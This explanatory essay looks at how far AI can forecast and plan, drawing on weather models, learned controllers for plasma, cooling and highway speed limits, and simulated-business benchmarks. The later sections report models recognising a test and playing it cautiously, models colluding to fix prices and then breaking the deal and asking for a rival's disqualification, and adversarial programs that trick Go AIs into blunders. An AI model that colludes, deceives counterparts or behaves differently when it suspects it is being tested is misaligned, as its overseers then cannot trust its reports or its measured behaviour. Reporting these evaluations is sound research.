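A decisive contest would give three groups the same questions at the same time: AI systems alone, teams of superforecasters with simple tools, and teams with full use of the AI systems. The teams could talk and update their forecasts. The organisers would keep market prices out of the prompts, or report how far each group beat them, and would state in advance how large a lead counts as meaningful. The contest would also need more questions than the 99 used in the spring, which gave an interval of about 3.6 points either way. Halving that interval would take roughly 400 questions. If AI systems alone beat the teams with simple tools by the agreed margin for several seasons, the prediction would be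 false. If their lead stayed below that margin while the underlying models kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that people with simple tools are already near the limit. The institute's new round will replace the 2024 baseline, but it will provide little evidence about teams if the superforecasters again work alone and answer only once.

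## How far ahead skill helps, and whether forecasts can guide action

To guide a plan, a forecast has to reach as far ahead as the plan does and show what would happen if the planner acted, which a good contest score alone doesn't guarantee.

Barak and Edelman expect the first requirement to limit even the best planner, because they think extra skill helps less at longer horizons. They call companies, countries and other large systems "chaotic", though they explain in a footnote that they use the word loosely, for systems in which small initial differences matter a great deal later.

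### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error in what a forecaster knows about today grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ (lambda) is the rate of growth. If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction limit:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose the dam's engineers know the temperature over the mountains to within half a degree, and errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If a forecast 8 degrees off is no better than a guess from the calendar, the forecast is useful for four doublings, or 8 days. Each tenfold improvement in the instruments' accuracy would add ln(10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days, so a 30-day forecast would require about 2,000 times the original accuracy. A better planner can reduce the initial error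 δ₀ but not λ, which depends on the environment.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In the real atmosphere, each further tenfold cut may add less time than the last, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. If the first cut added 6.6 days, the second 3.3 and so on, better instruments could never add more than 13.2 days in total.

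A few extra days of warning can still be valuable. If the agency needs 10 days to lower the lake safely, extending the forecast from 8 days to 14 gives it enough time.

Economies may not follow the formula. Statistical tests on national output have mostly given a negative λ, which means small differences fade instead of growing. Output is still hard to predict because new shocks keep arriving. Measuring today's economy more precisely would then help very little unless the forecaster could predict the next shock.

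### Correcting errors instead of foreseeing them

A limit on how far ahead a system can be predicted is a much weaker limit on how well it can be controlled. A person can balance a uniform metre-long pole on a fingertip, even though small tilts grow quickly. The growth rate, λ, is about 3.8 per second, so a small uncorrected tilt doubles in less than a fifth of a second. A tilt of a tenth of a degree grows to 20 degrees in about 1.4 seconds, and measuring it ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 0.6 seconds.

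A machine that measures a pole's tilt to within a tenth of a degree and corrects it ten times a second can keep the pole up all day, because the error left after each correction grows by only about 50% before the next one. The machine can do this without predicting where the pole would be in two seconds.

A controller must sense, decide and act in less time than T, and its corrections must be strong enough. The dam's board doesn't need to know the weather in three weeks if the gates can release water as fast as any storm brings it in. It needs foresight mainly for choices it can't correct soon after, such as where to build the dam.

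Barak and Edelman's limit on foresight therefore protects people less than it seems to. A machine that predicts next year no better than people do could still take control wherever it corrects errors faster than they can. People can likewise stay in control without matching a machine's foresight if they correct errors fast enough for the task.

### Growth that does not settle

Kosoy objects to how Barak and Edelman apply chaos theory, on the grounds that wealth and technology keep growing. In many chaotic systems with a limited range of possible states, the starting point eventually stops mattering. Today's weather is almost no help in predicting the weather on this date next year, so the best forecast is the usual weather for that time of year. Wealth and technology have no such limit on the relevant timescales, so an early lead could still matter decades later.

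Barak replied that such a future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may keep growing, but a fairly simple baseline, such as a trend line, captures it best. The chaotic part is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so simple rules achieve most of the accuracy possible at long range.

This answer is more convincing about forecasting than about power. Suppose two investment firms start with the same amount of money and are equally bad at predicting next year, but one is slightly better at predicting next week and gains half a percent on its rival every week. After ten years it has about 13 times as much money as its rival, without having had a ten-year strategy. In practice the lead would probably shrink as the rival copied its methods and good investments ran out. Barak and Edelman could also reply that people would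 use short-term AI to make the same gains. But an advantage confined to short horizons can still build up into a large lead in resources.

Choosing the simple baseline is also difficult, because a trend fitted to the past fifty years of economic growth implies a very different future from one fitted to the past ten thousand years.

### What learned weather models have added

Barak and Edelman used weather as their main analogy, and weather forecasting has changed a great deal since they wrote. A physics-based model solves equations for how the atmosphere behaves, while a learned model learns patterns from records of past weather. But *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out that most learned models train on data that physics-based models helped to produce.

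The best evidence that learning extends the useful range of forecasts comes from a real-time competition that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran in 2025 for subseasonal forecasts, those made more than about two weeks ahead. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the winning method, which learns the systematic errors in a model's past forecasts and corrects new ones. It ranked first for every weather variable and lead time, ahead of the physics-based models of six forecasting centres and the systems of 34 teams. In tests on ECMWF's own models, the method doubled the AI model's modest subseasonal skill and improved the physics-based model's forecasts for 91% of pressure targets, 92% of temperature targets and 98% of rain and snow targets.

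Entrants in a real-time contest can't see the outcomes in advance, so this is strong evidence that learned systems can do better than physics-based models alone beyond two weeks. But the gain came from removing persistent errors, not from following individual storms further ahead. This fits Barak's division between a simple predictable part and noise quite well. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) found that by the third week most of the remaining predictability was in the tropics and over the oceans, which is little help in operating a dam far inland in the middle latitudes.

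Vonich and Hakim found some forecast skill as far as 33 days ahead, but they used hindsight. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a learned weather model, until its forecasts matched weather that had already happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. The 33-day result came from a smaller set of forecasts, which they tuned over 32 days.

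Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. When Vonich and Hakim tuned only the first 14 days, the forecasts stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. This is roughly what one would expect, because a forecast that is nearly right on day 14 is about as good as a fresh one made that day, and ordinary forecasts stay useful for roughly two weeks.

The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at most. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting conditions and improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Vonich and Hakim then accepted only changes to the starting conditions that helped both models. This narrowed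 the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in the starting data. The 33-day result suggests that the two-week limit may not be a law of nature, but no forecaster has achieved that range in advance.

Two other results are reasons for caution. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) presents a learned model whose weather maps still look realistic 60 days ahead, but a realistic map can be completely wrong about the weather on a given day. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a learned model that was worse than the physics-based model it had learned from at forecasting all but the lightest rain over the United States, and dam operators care most about heavy rain. The learned model's training penalised a slightly misplaced storm twice, once for forecasting rain where none fell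 and once for missing the rain that fell nearby.

### Measuring avoidable error

Outside weather forecasting, it is hard to tell how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable, because history happens only once. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute get round this by using simulated worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) gave language models a report on turn 60 of a game of Freeciv and asked about later turns. Freeciv is a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-run nations build cities, trade and fight.

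On questions with a numerical answer, such as how many cities a nation would have, the average error was 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues also checked whether models with higher general ability forecast better. On yes-or-no questions, the correlation between ability and accuracy fell from 0.63 at 30 turns to 0.29 at 150 turns, as Barak and Edelman would predict, but rose to 0.56 at 210 turns. With only 31 models, some of this variation could be due to chance.

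A new version in November, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, separates avoidable error from bad luck. They replayed each of eight saved games 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a nation loses a war in 300 of the replays, the right forecast is 30%, and a forecast f scores

(f − q)²

where q is the share of replays in which the event happened. A perfect forecaster would score 0 however unpredictable the game was.

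The 24 models averaged 0.141 on questions where the right answer was between 5% and 95%, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 38 percentage points. The best model scored 0.103, worse than the 0.074 scored by a base rate of how often similar things happened in the other games. Chaos can't explain this result, because the score excludes error due to chance.

The comparison disadvantaged the models in some ways. They had no access to the other games, and the reports left out details that affected the replays. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at the lowest available reasoning setting where they could control it. Still, the models consistently underestimated growth at long range. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. At 150 turns ahead, they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. In a test on historical measles outbreaks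 in the United States, they exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead.

The models made the opposite error with rare events, overestimating their probability. In a city-building simulation based on *SimCity*, they gave events with an average probability of 1.5% average forecasts of 5% to 30%, depending on the model. Errors of this size can change decisions. With the rewards in the earlier two-week example, the water agency should lower its lake once the chance of a storm passes about 15%. If a model put a very unlikely storm at 30%, the agency would release the farmers' water unnecessarily.

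### When a correct forecast misleads a planner

Election forecasts can mislead a voter just as the dam's flood records could mislead a planner. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. But a voter wants to know whether the Democrats' policies would harm the economy.

Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of already being bad by election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it isn't, and their policies don't affect the economy by 2027. A bad economy would then follow 67% of Democratic wins but only 25% of Democratic defeats. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the difference between them as the effect of Democratic policies would blame the Democrats for a downturn that helped them win.

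Prediction markets can't easily solve this, because they have to pay out on something observable, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the other candidate had won. The people Alexander spoke to suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. A forecaster would add conditions such as the state of the economy before the election and whether the country was at war, then compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

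Omitting a common cause would leave the answer misleading, as it did with the dam's logs, but adjusting for the wrong factor can also distort it. For example, holding post-election business confidence fixed would hide any damage the new government did by frightening businesses.

The separate forecasts also have to fit together. FutureSearch produces both branches of a conditional forecast jointly for this reason, but language models are not reliably consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for probabilities of events in stock market data, then calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning against them. For example, a model that gives 60% to a share rising and 50% to it not rising should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that will return exactly $1. The models were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had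 richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse. A forecast assembled from 1,024 connected pieces looks especially vulnerable to such inconsistency.

### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasting about a year before his November 2026 essay and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters.

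In their November tests, Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast an event in Freeciv, then told them one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a nation had lost three cities, and asked again. The right answer was the share of replays in which the event happened, counting only replays where the fact held. Where the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average the new fact made their forecasts no better.

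Most of the models' error was present before they were given the new fact. Their average error score after the update was 0.119, while someone who knew the true original probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. A planner using these models would gain more from improving their ordinary forecasts of the game than from improving how they update.

Those questions are conditional, not causal, because the fact arose naturally in the game. To test causal questions, Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people. They asked how many people would catch the disease if a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21, and ran the simulation with and without the vaccine to get the answers. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and models with higher general ability did better still. But it is common knowledge that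 vaccines reduce infections, and the question contained no misleading correlation. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from standard textbook equations that used only information in the report.

For causal forecasting, the institute plans to go back to a saved Freeciv game, change exactly one thing and play on. In a small pilot of this in the June version, Lee and colleagues switched a nation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Telling the models about the change improved the forecasts of all nine on average, but Lee and colleagues describe the pilot as a demonstration, and it did not test whether models can distinguish a cause from a correlation.

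To test that, researchers would have to ask about the same change in both ways. Suppose that in ordinary replays nations tend to become republics when they are already rich. Republics would then do well afterwards even if the switch had no effect, and editing the saved game would reveal its real effect. Researchers could pick many cases where the two answers differ widely and ask models for both. If the models' causal forecasts matched the edited games about as well as their ordinary forecasts matched the ordinary replays, the models could supply the kind of forecast a planner needs, at least within a game. If their causal forecasts stayed close to the correlation, good results in forecasting contests would be weak evidence of how well they could plan.

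The institute's only human trial so far had ten members of the public, whose combined forecasts were no better than giving every option equal probability, so superforecasters would have to answer the same questions. For real policies, the closest equivalent is to have people and AI systems predict the results of randomised trials before publication.

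## Machine control of board games and physical systems

A learned planner can get almost unlimited practice at board games but much less with fusion machines, cooling plants and roads. Even so, learned planners now control some of these too. When engineers have compared learned planners with good conventional controllers, the gains have mostly been modest.

### How machines passed people at board games

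*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from random moves, given only the rules. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level and beat a world-champion program in each game. Two years later, MuZero matched AlphaZero and set records on Atari video games. The method was general, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

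Games suit this kind of training unusually well. Each one ends with an undisputed result, so the program always has a clear score. It can play against itself for little more than the cost of computing. Losing does no harm, and the program can return to the same starting position and try something else.

A real machine provides far less practice. For *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues had records of about 16,000 experiments on DIII-D, an American fusion machine. The records span more than a decade, but each experiment typically lasted four or five seconds, so they total about 20 hours.

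### Fusion plasma

DIII-D is a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold heat but makes it unstable, so any drift up or down grows unless something corrects it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, which is much too fast for a person to correct. At EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, 95 of 251 recent experiments ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift caused 77% of those disruptions.

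Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a neural network to prevent the plasma's vertical drift. The network takes the plasma's height as input and sets the voltage on a control coil. It was trained in a simulator based on records of an earlier experiment, with a reward for each step that brought the plasma closer to the middle, and its weights were then fixed. On the real machine, it had to stay within the power supply's voltage limits, and it controlled the coil only during a window the engineers set in advance, which lasted a fifth of a second in one experiment.

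The rest of the time, EXL-50U used its usual PID controller, a standard device that bases each correction on the present error, the running total of past errors and how fast the error is changing. In seven experiments, Xing and colleagues compared the last tenth of a second under PID with the first tenth under the learned controller. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, but the learned controller used less voltage in every experiment. The PID controller always ran first, so changes in the plasma could explain some of the difference.

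In simulation, the learned controller initially followed a moving target less accurately than PID. Xing and colleagues then gave it a running total of past errors, one of PID's three components. Its error score fell from 14.1 to 3.1, compared with 6.7 for PID.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for server rooms in a large commercial data centre. It reads about 80 values, including temperatures around the server racks and the servers' power use. It sets the fan speed and cold-water valve of every cooling unit, a total of 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Most data centres instead give each unit its own PID controller, which engineers tune by hand and run cautiously to prevent overheating.

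Zhan and colleagues had no reliable simulator and could not let an untrained controller experiment on live servers, so they trained it on logs from the existing controls. They also built in some knowledge of the room, such as which sensors were near which cooling units. The reward penalised energy use and air above a safe temperature. In 2,000 hours of tests, the controller cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% without breaking any safety limit. Cooling typically takes 30% to 40% of a large data centre's electricity, so the controller would save at most about 8% of the total.

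An older trial compared a learned controller with hand-written rules more carefully. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran at a university and a commercial building. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the controller and the rules. They discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the baseline was stronger than in an average building.

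The learned controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The building's own safety checks could also change any action before it reached the equipment. The savings were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, probably because the equipment was already running near full capacity, which left the controller few choices.

All these figures are well below the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the claim had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from working plants still lags behind the development of algorithms.

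### Speed limits near Nashville

Since March 2024, a learned system has set speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, to slow drivers down before they reach a traffic jam. According to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each of 67 overhead signs uses a copy of the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, the network reads the speed and density of traffic at two nearby radar sensors, along with the limit that the next sign down the road is about to show. It then chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour.

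Zhang and colleagues trained the network in a traffic simulator, on seven miles of road with eight signs, and assumed that only 5% of drivers would choose to obey. The reward favored low limits in a jam, gradual steps on the way into it and high limits on a clear road. On the real highway, engineers added these restrictions:

- The limit can fall by no more than 10 miles an hour from one sign to the next.
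- It has to stay close to the actual speed of the traffic.
- It can never exceed the legal maximum for that stretch.
- A sign cannot show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it.

The traffic centre wanted limits it could easily explain to drivers, even though this ruled out more exotic ways of breaking up waves of stop-and-go traffic.

Zhang and colleagues report that the network's decisions took effect unchanged up to 98% of the time. The full results vary more:

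| Decisions that took effect unchanged | All signs | Signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, rush hour | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, rush hour | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The network was trained as if every sign could show 70, so where the legal maximum was lower, the safety software had to correct its decisions whenever the road was clear. Even at the other signs, the software changed more than one in eight decisions during the eastbound rush hour.

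When traffic ahead was slower than 30 miles an hour, the learned system gave the right warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based system that had controlled the signs before. Both gave false warnings at about the same rate. With finer traffic data, the same network would have reached 94.0%. The learned system responded to unexpected jams in under a minute on average, while the rule-based system took just over two minutes. The traffic centre's reports of these incidents came more than nine minutes after the incidents began, and some of its staff now use the signs to find crashes.

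The evidence on safety is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report a 26% fall in the crash rate, but they seem to have got this figure by adding a 14% fall to a 12% rise. Crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 a month to 15.8, at times when the signs showed a reduced limit or would have shown one. Crashes at other times rose by 12%. The total stayed at about 42 a month while traffic grew by 6.6%. Chance alone would produce a 14% change about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, halved from 7.2 a month to 3.6, and chance is a much less likely explanation for this drop. But the old rules ran the signs for most of the year these figures cover, so the figures are evidence for variable speed limits and can't be used to measure what learning added.

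Results for learned traffic signals come mostly from simulations and depend heavily on what the signals are compared with. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), learned signals cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timing, but by 34.4% compared with signals that respond to arriving vehicles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticizes the frequent use of fixed timing as the main baseline, since cities' adaptive systems are more advanced.

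### How learned controllers fail

A controller can fail because the physical system stops behaving like its simulator. In one EXL-50U experiment, the network held the plasma steady for a tenth of a second. It was still controlling the plasma as the plasma current fell, but the plasma drifted away from the center and swung more and more widely.

Sensors cause a similar problem. Researchers often train controllers on measurements cleaned up after an experiment, but a live controller receives noisier ones. In a simulation with live-style readings, Sonker and colleagues' controller for plasma rotation did about two and a half times as badly when trained only on clean data, so they trained the final version on simulated live readings. In two real experiments, it still missed the rotation target by about 20% and the temperature target by about 50%. In the rotation test, the controller overshot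 after responding to a large spike in the sensor readings that was probably false. Sonker and colleagues call the experiments demonstrations and add that sensors and equipment often fail during real tests, and that their training did not include such failures.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, added an error to one measurement in a simulated plasma. The controller adjusted the plasma to bring the false reading back towards its target. They count this as a success because it shows that the controller responds to feedback and hasn't just memorised a sequence of actions. But this also means a faulty gauge can lead a good controller to the wrong result. Several gauges can help, and Luo and colleagues' system learned to correct for some badly calibrated temperature sensors.

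Luo and colleagues also ran into the problem of causal forecasting in practice. The hand-written rules nearly always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so the old logs contained little evidence of what other actions would do. The model often predicted energy use from the state of the building alone. Its predictions fitted the logs well but were useless for choosing a setting. The engineers found the fault by changing a setting and checking whether the predictions changed as expected. They then relied more on data from the learned controller, whose actions were more varied.

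Game-playing programs, unlike programs that control cooling plants, face opponents who look for their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97% of the games. These programs won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders that a competent person would avoid, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs, and skilled human players could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

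Later defenses have not solved this. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found variations on the original attack. A high average level of play is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe against someone looking for its worst case. A controller in a market or a war would probably be harder to protect than a Go program, because it would lack fixed rules and unlimited practice.

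### What people still control

In these trials on real equipment, the learned controllers replaced older automatic systems. People had stopped making the moment-to-moment decisions long before, so the trials don't measure how much better machines are than skilled operators. People chose where the plasma should be, how warm the servers could get and how sharply a speed limit could fall, an arrangement close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for a nuclear reactor.

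Choosing the permitted range is hard. Luo and colleagues found that a building manager could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permitted action. People also can't review each decision on Interstate 24, where the 67 signs require 134 decisions a minute. They can go back to the old rules and accept worse warnings, but only while somebody maintains the old system. On the delegation view, such fallbacks would gradually disappear.

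The range also limits what a better planner can achieve. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that the best possible speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on 5.6 kilometres of the same highway over eight congested days, and between 17% and 89% on single days. No controller could have removed the rest by changing speed limits. It would have needed other powers, such as closing ramps or charging tolls, which people would have had to grant.

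### Whether the gains would carry over

Markets, companies and governments lack most of what made AlphaZero possible. People disagree about what counts as success, practice is expensive and nobody can reset the environment. Results from games are therefore weak evidence about how planning systems would perform in these settings. The cooling trials are more relevant, because the controllers improved on conventional ones despite limited data and no reliable simulator. But the effects of the controllers' actions appeared within minutes or hours. Luo and colleagues did not let their controller choose the order in which the chillers run, partly because the effects of that choice last for weeks. Their trial therefore provides little evidence about plans whose results arrive late.

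More trials that alternate between a learned controller and the best conventional one would provide better evidence. They should include new sites, a full year of weather and real equipment failures, and an independent team should try to defeat the learned controller. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) sets similar conditions for traffic signal controllers, which should cope with unexpected demand and not need training from scratch for every new road network.

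Such trials would be slow wherever the outcome that matters is rare. At the crash rates on Interstate 24, researchers would need about 40 months under each system to have a good chance of detecting a 14% difference, which would take nearly seven years on one highway or about a year on seven similar ones. If learned controllers kept their advantage at sites and in conditions they had never trained on, that would be good reason to expect gains in less orderly environments with quick feedback. Much of the gain would depend on the engineers, however, if every new site needed months of expert adjustment.

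## Machines running businesses and long projects

The effect of a cooling setting is clear within hours, but a shopkeeper may wait weeks to learn that an order was a mistake. Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in charge of simulated businesses and a few real ones. The best agents now make steady profits in a simple simulation, but the real shops have mostly lost money. None of these tests has shown an AI manager outperforming a good human one.

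### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. A model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model can't pay this for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

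Some suppliers cheat by quoting unreasonable prices or by offering one deal and then switching to a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a model that keeps buying in December lowers its score by whatever it spends on stock it doesn't sell.

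According to Andon Labs, the best models work at the same pace all year and find goods at low prices. Purchase prices matter because paying 40% more for a drink that normally costs $1 and sells for $2 cuts the profit from $1 to 60 cents.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
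| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The figures for Gemini and Fable come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from mid-November. Most of the others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In September, Andon Labs estimated that the top score was rising by about $822 a month.

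Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is one of the strongest public models. All year it wrote that it suspected a test, and it recalled details of the original paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed small orders without wholesale discounts, paying 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs blames this caution for only part of the low score. But if a model recognises the test, its score partly reflects its guesses about the test, and other models may also recognise it without writing that down.

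### Whether people would do better

Commentators often compare these scores with a human figure of about $63,000 a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes the figure to an Andon Labs estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, and concludes that even the top models capture "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". Gemini's balance is about 26% of $63,000. No person actually earned that amount, and a human player would have to find the good suppliers, spot the cheats and stay careful through thousands of messages. The figure therefore indicates how much more money the models could make, but is little help in comparing them with people.

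The first version of the test did include a human score, from one person. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports that this player, who had no knowledge of the task, got through 67 simulated days in five hours and finished with $844, counting unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. One beginner's result is a poor measure of how human managers would do, so this comparison can't settle whether models outperform them either.

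The early models failed in strange ways. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, couldn't stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model failed in some runs, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when a model's working memory filled up.

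### A software company run for 500 days

Running a vending machine involves few decisions. Another problem is that a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so an agent can sometimes get a better deal by making promises it will never have to keep. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) raise this objection in *CEO-BENCH* and build a simulation in which explicit formulas decide almost everything.

The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. Revenue comes weeks after costs, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. Each simulated week the agent starts again with only its instructions and a file of its own notes.

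| Manager | Best final cash | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | not given |
| Estimated ceiling | $2.2 billion | not applicable |

The other 13 models finished below $1 million even in their best runs. Successors to all three leading models have since come out, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now.

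The simple rules kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose the best version after testing different settings in the simulator. The models had no such trial runs, so the comparison slightly favors the rules.

This result seems to support Barak and Edelman, who expect elaborate planning to add little over simple rules at long range. But the estimated ceiling is about 140 times what the rules earned, which is evidence against their view. If the estimate is even roughly right, much better strategies exist and current models can't find them. However, Chen and colleagues call the estimate loose, and a simulated market may reward clever analysis more than a real one does, because it runs on formulas that someone wrote and that analysis can uncover.

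In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their own cash a month ahead much more accurately than three weaker models did. Fable 5 was still revising its plan late in the run. Opus 4.8 built up some cash but then let its customer numbers fall to zero.

When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more than it started with, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. They take this as evidence that models are weak at coordinating decisions even for a short-term goal, but 50 days may also be too short for early spending to pay back. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for the one model they tried this with, so much of the difficulty seems to come from a changing market.

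### Price-fixing between machines

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models sell at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes a July 2026 simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. The models knew they were competing with other AI models but not which ones. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. That reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. The management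 sent the same noncommittal reply to every complaint and never intervened.

Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but that is its average from playing alone.)

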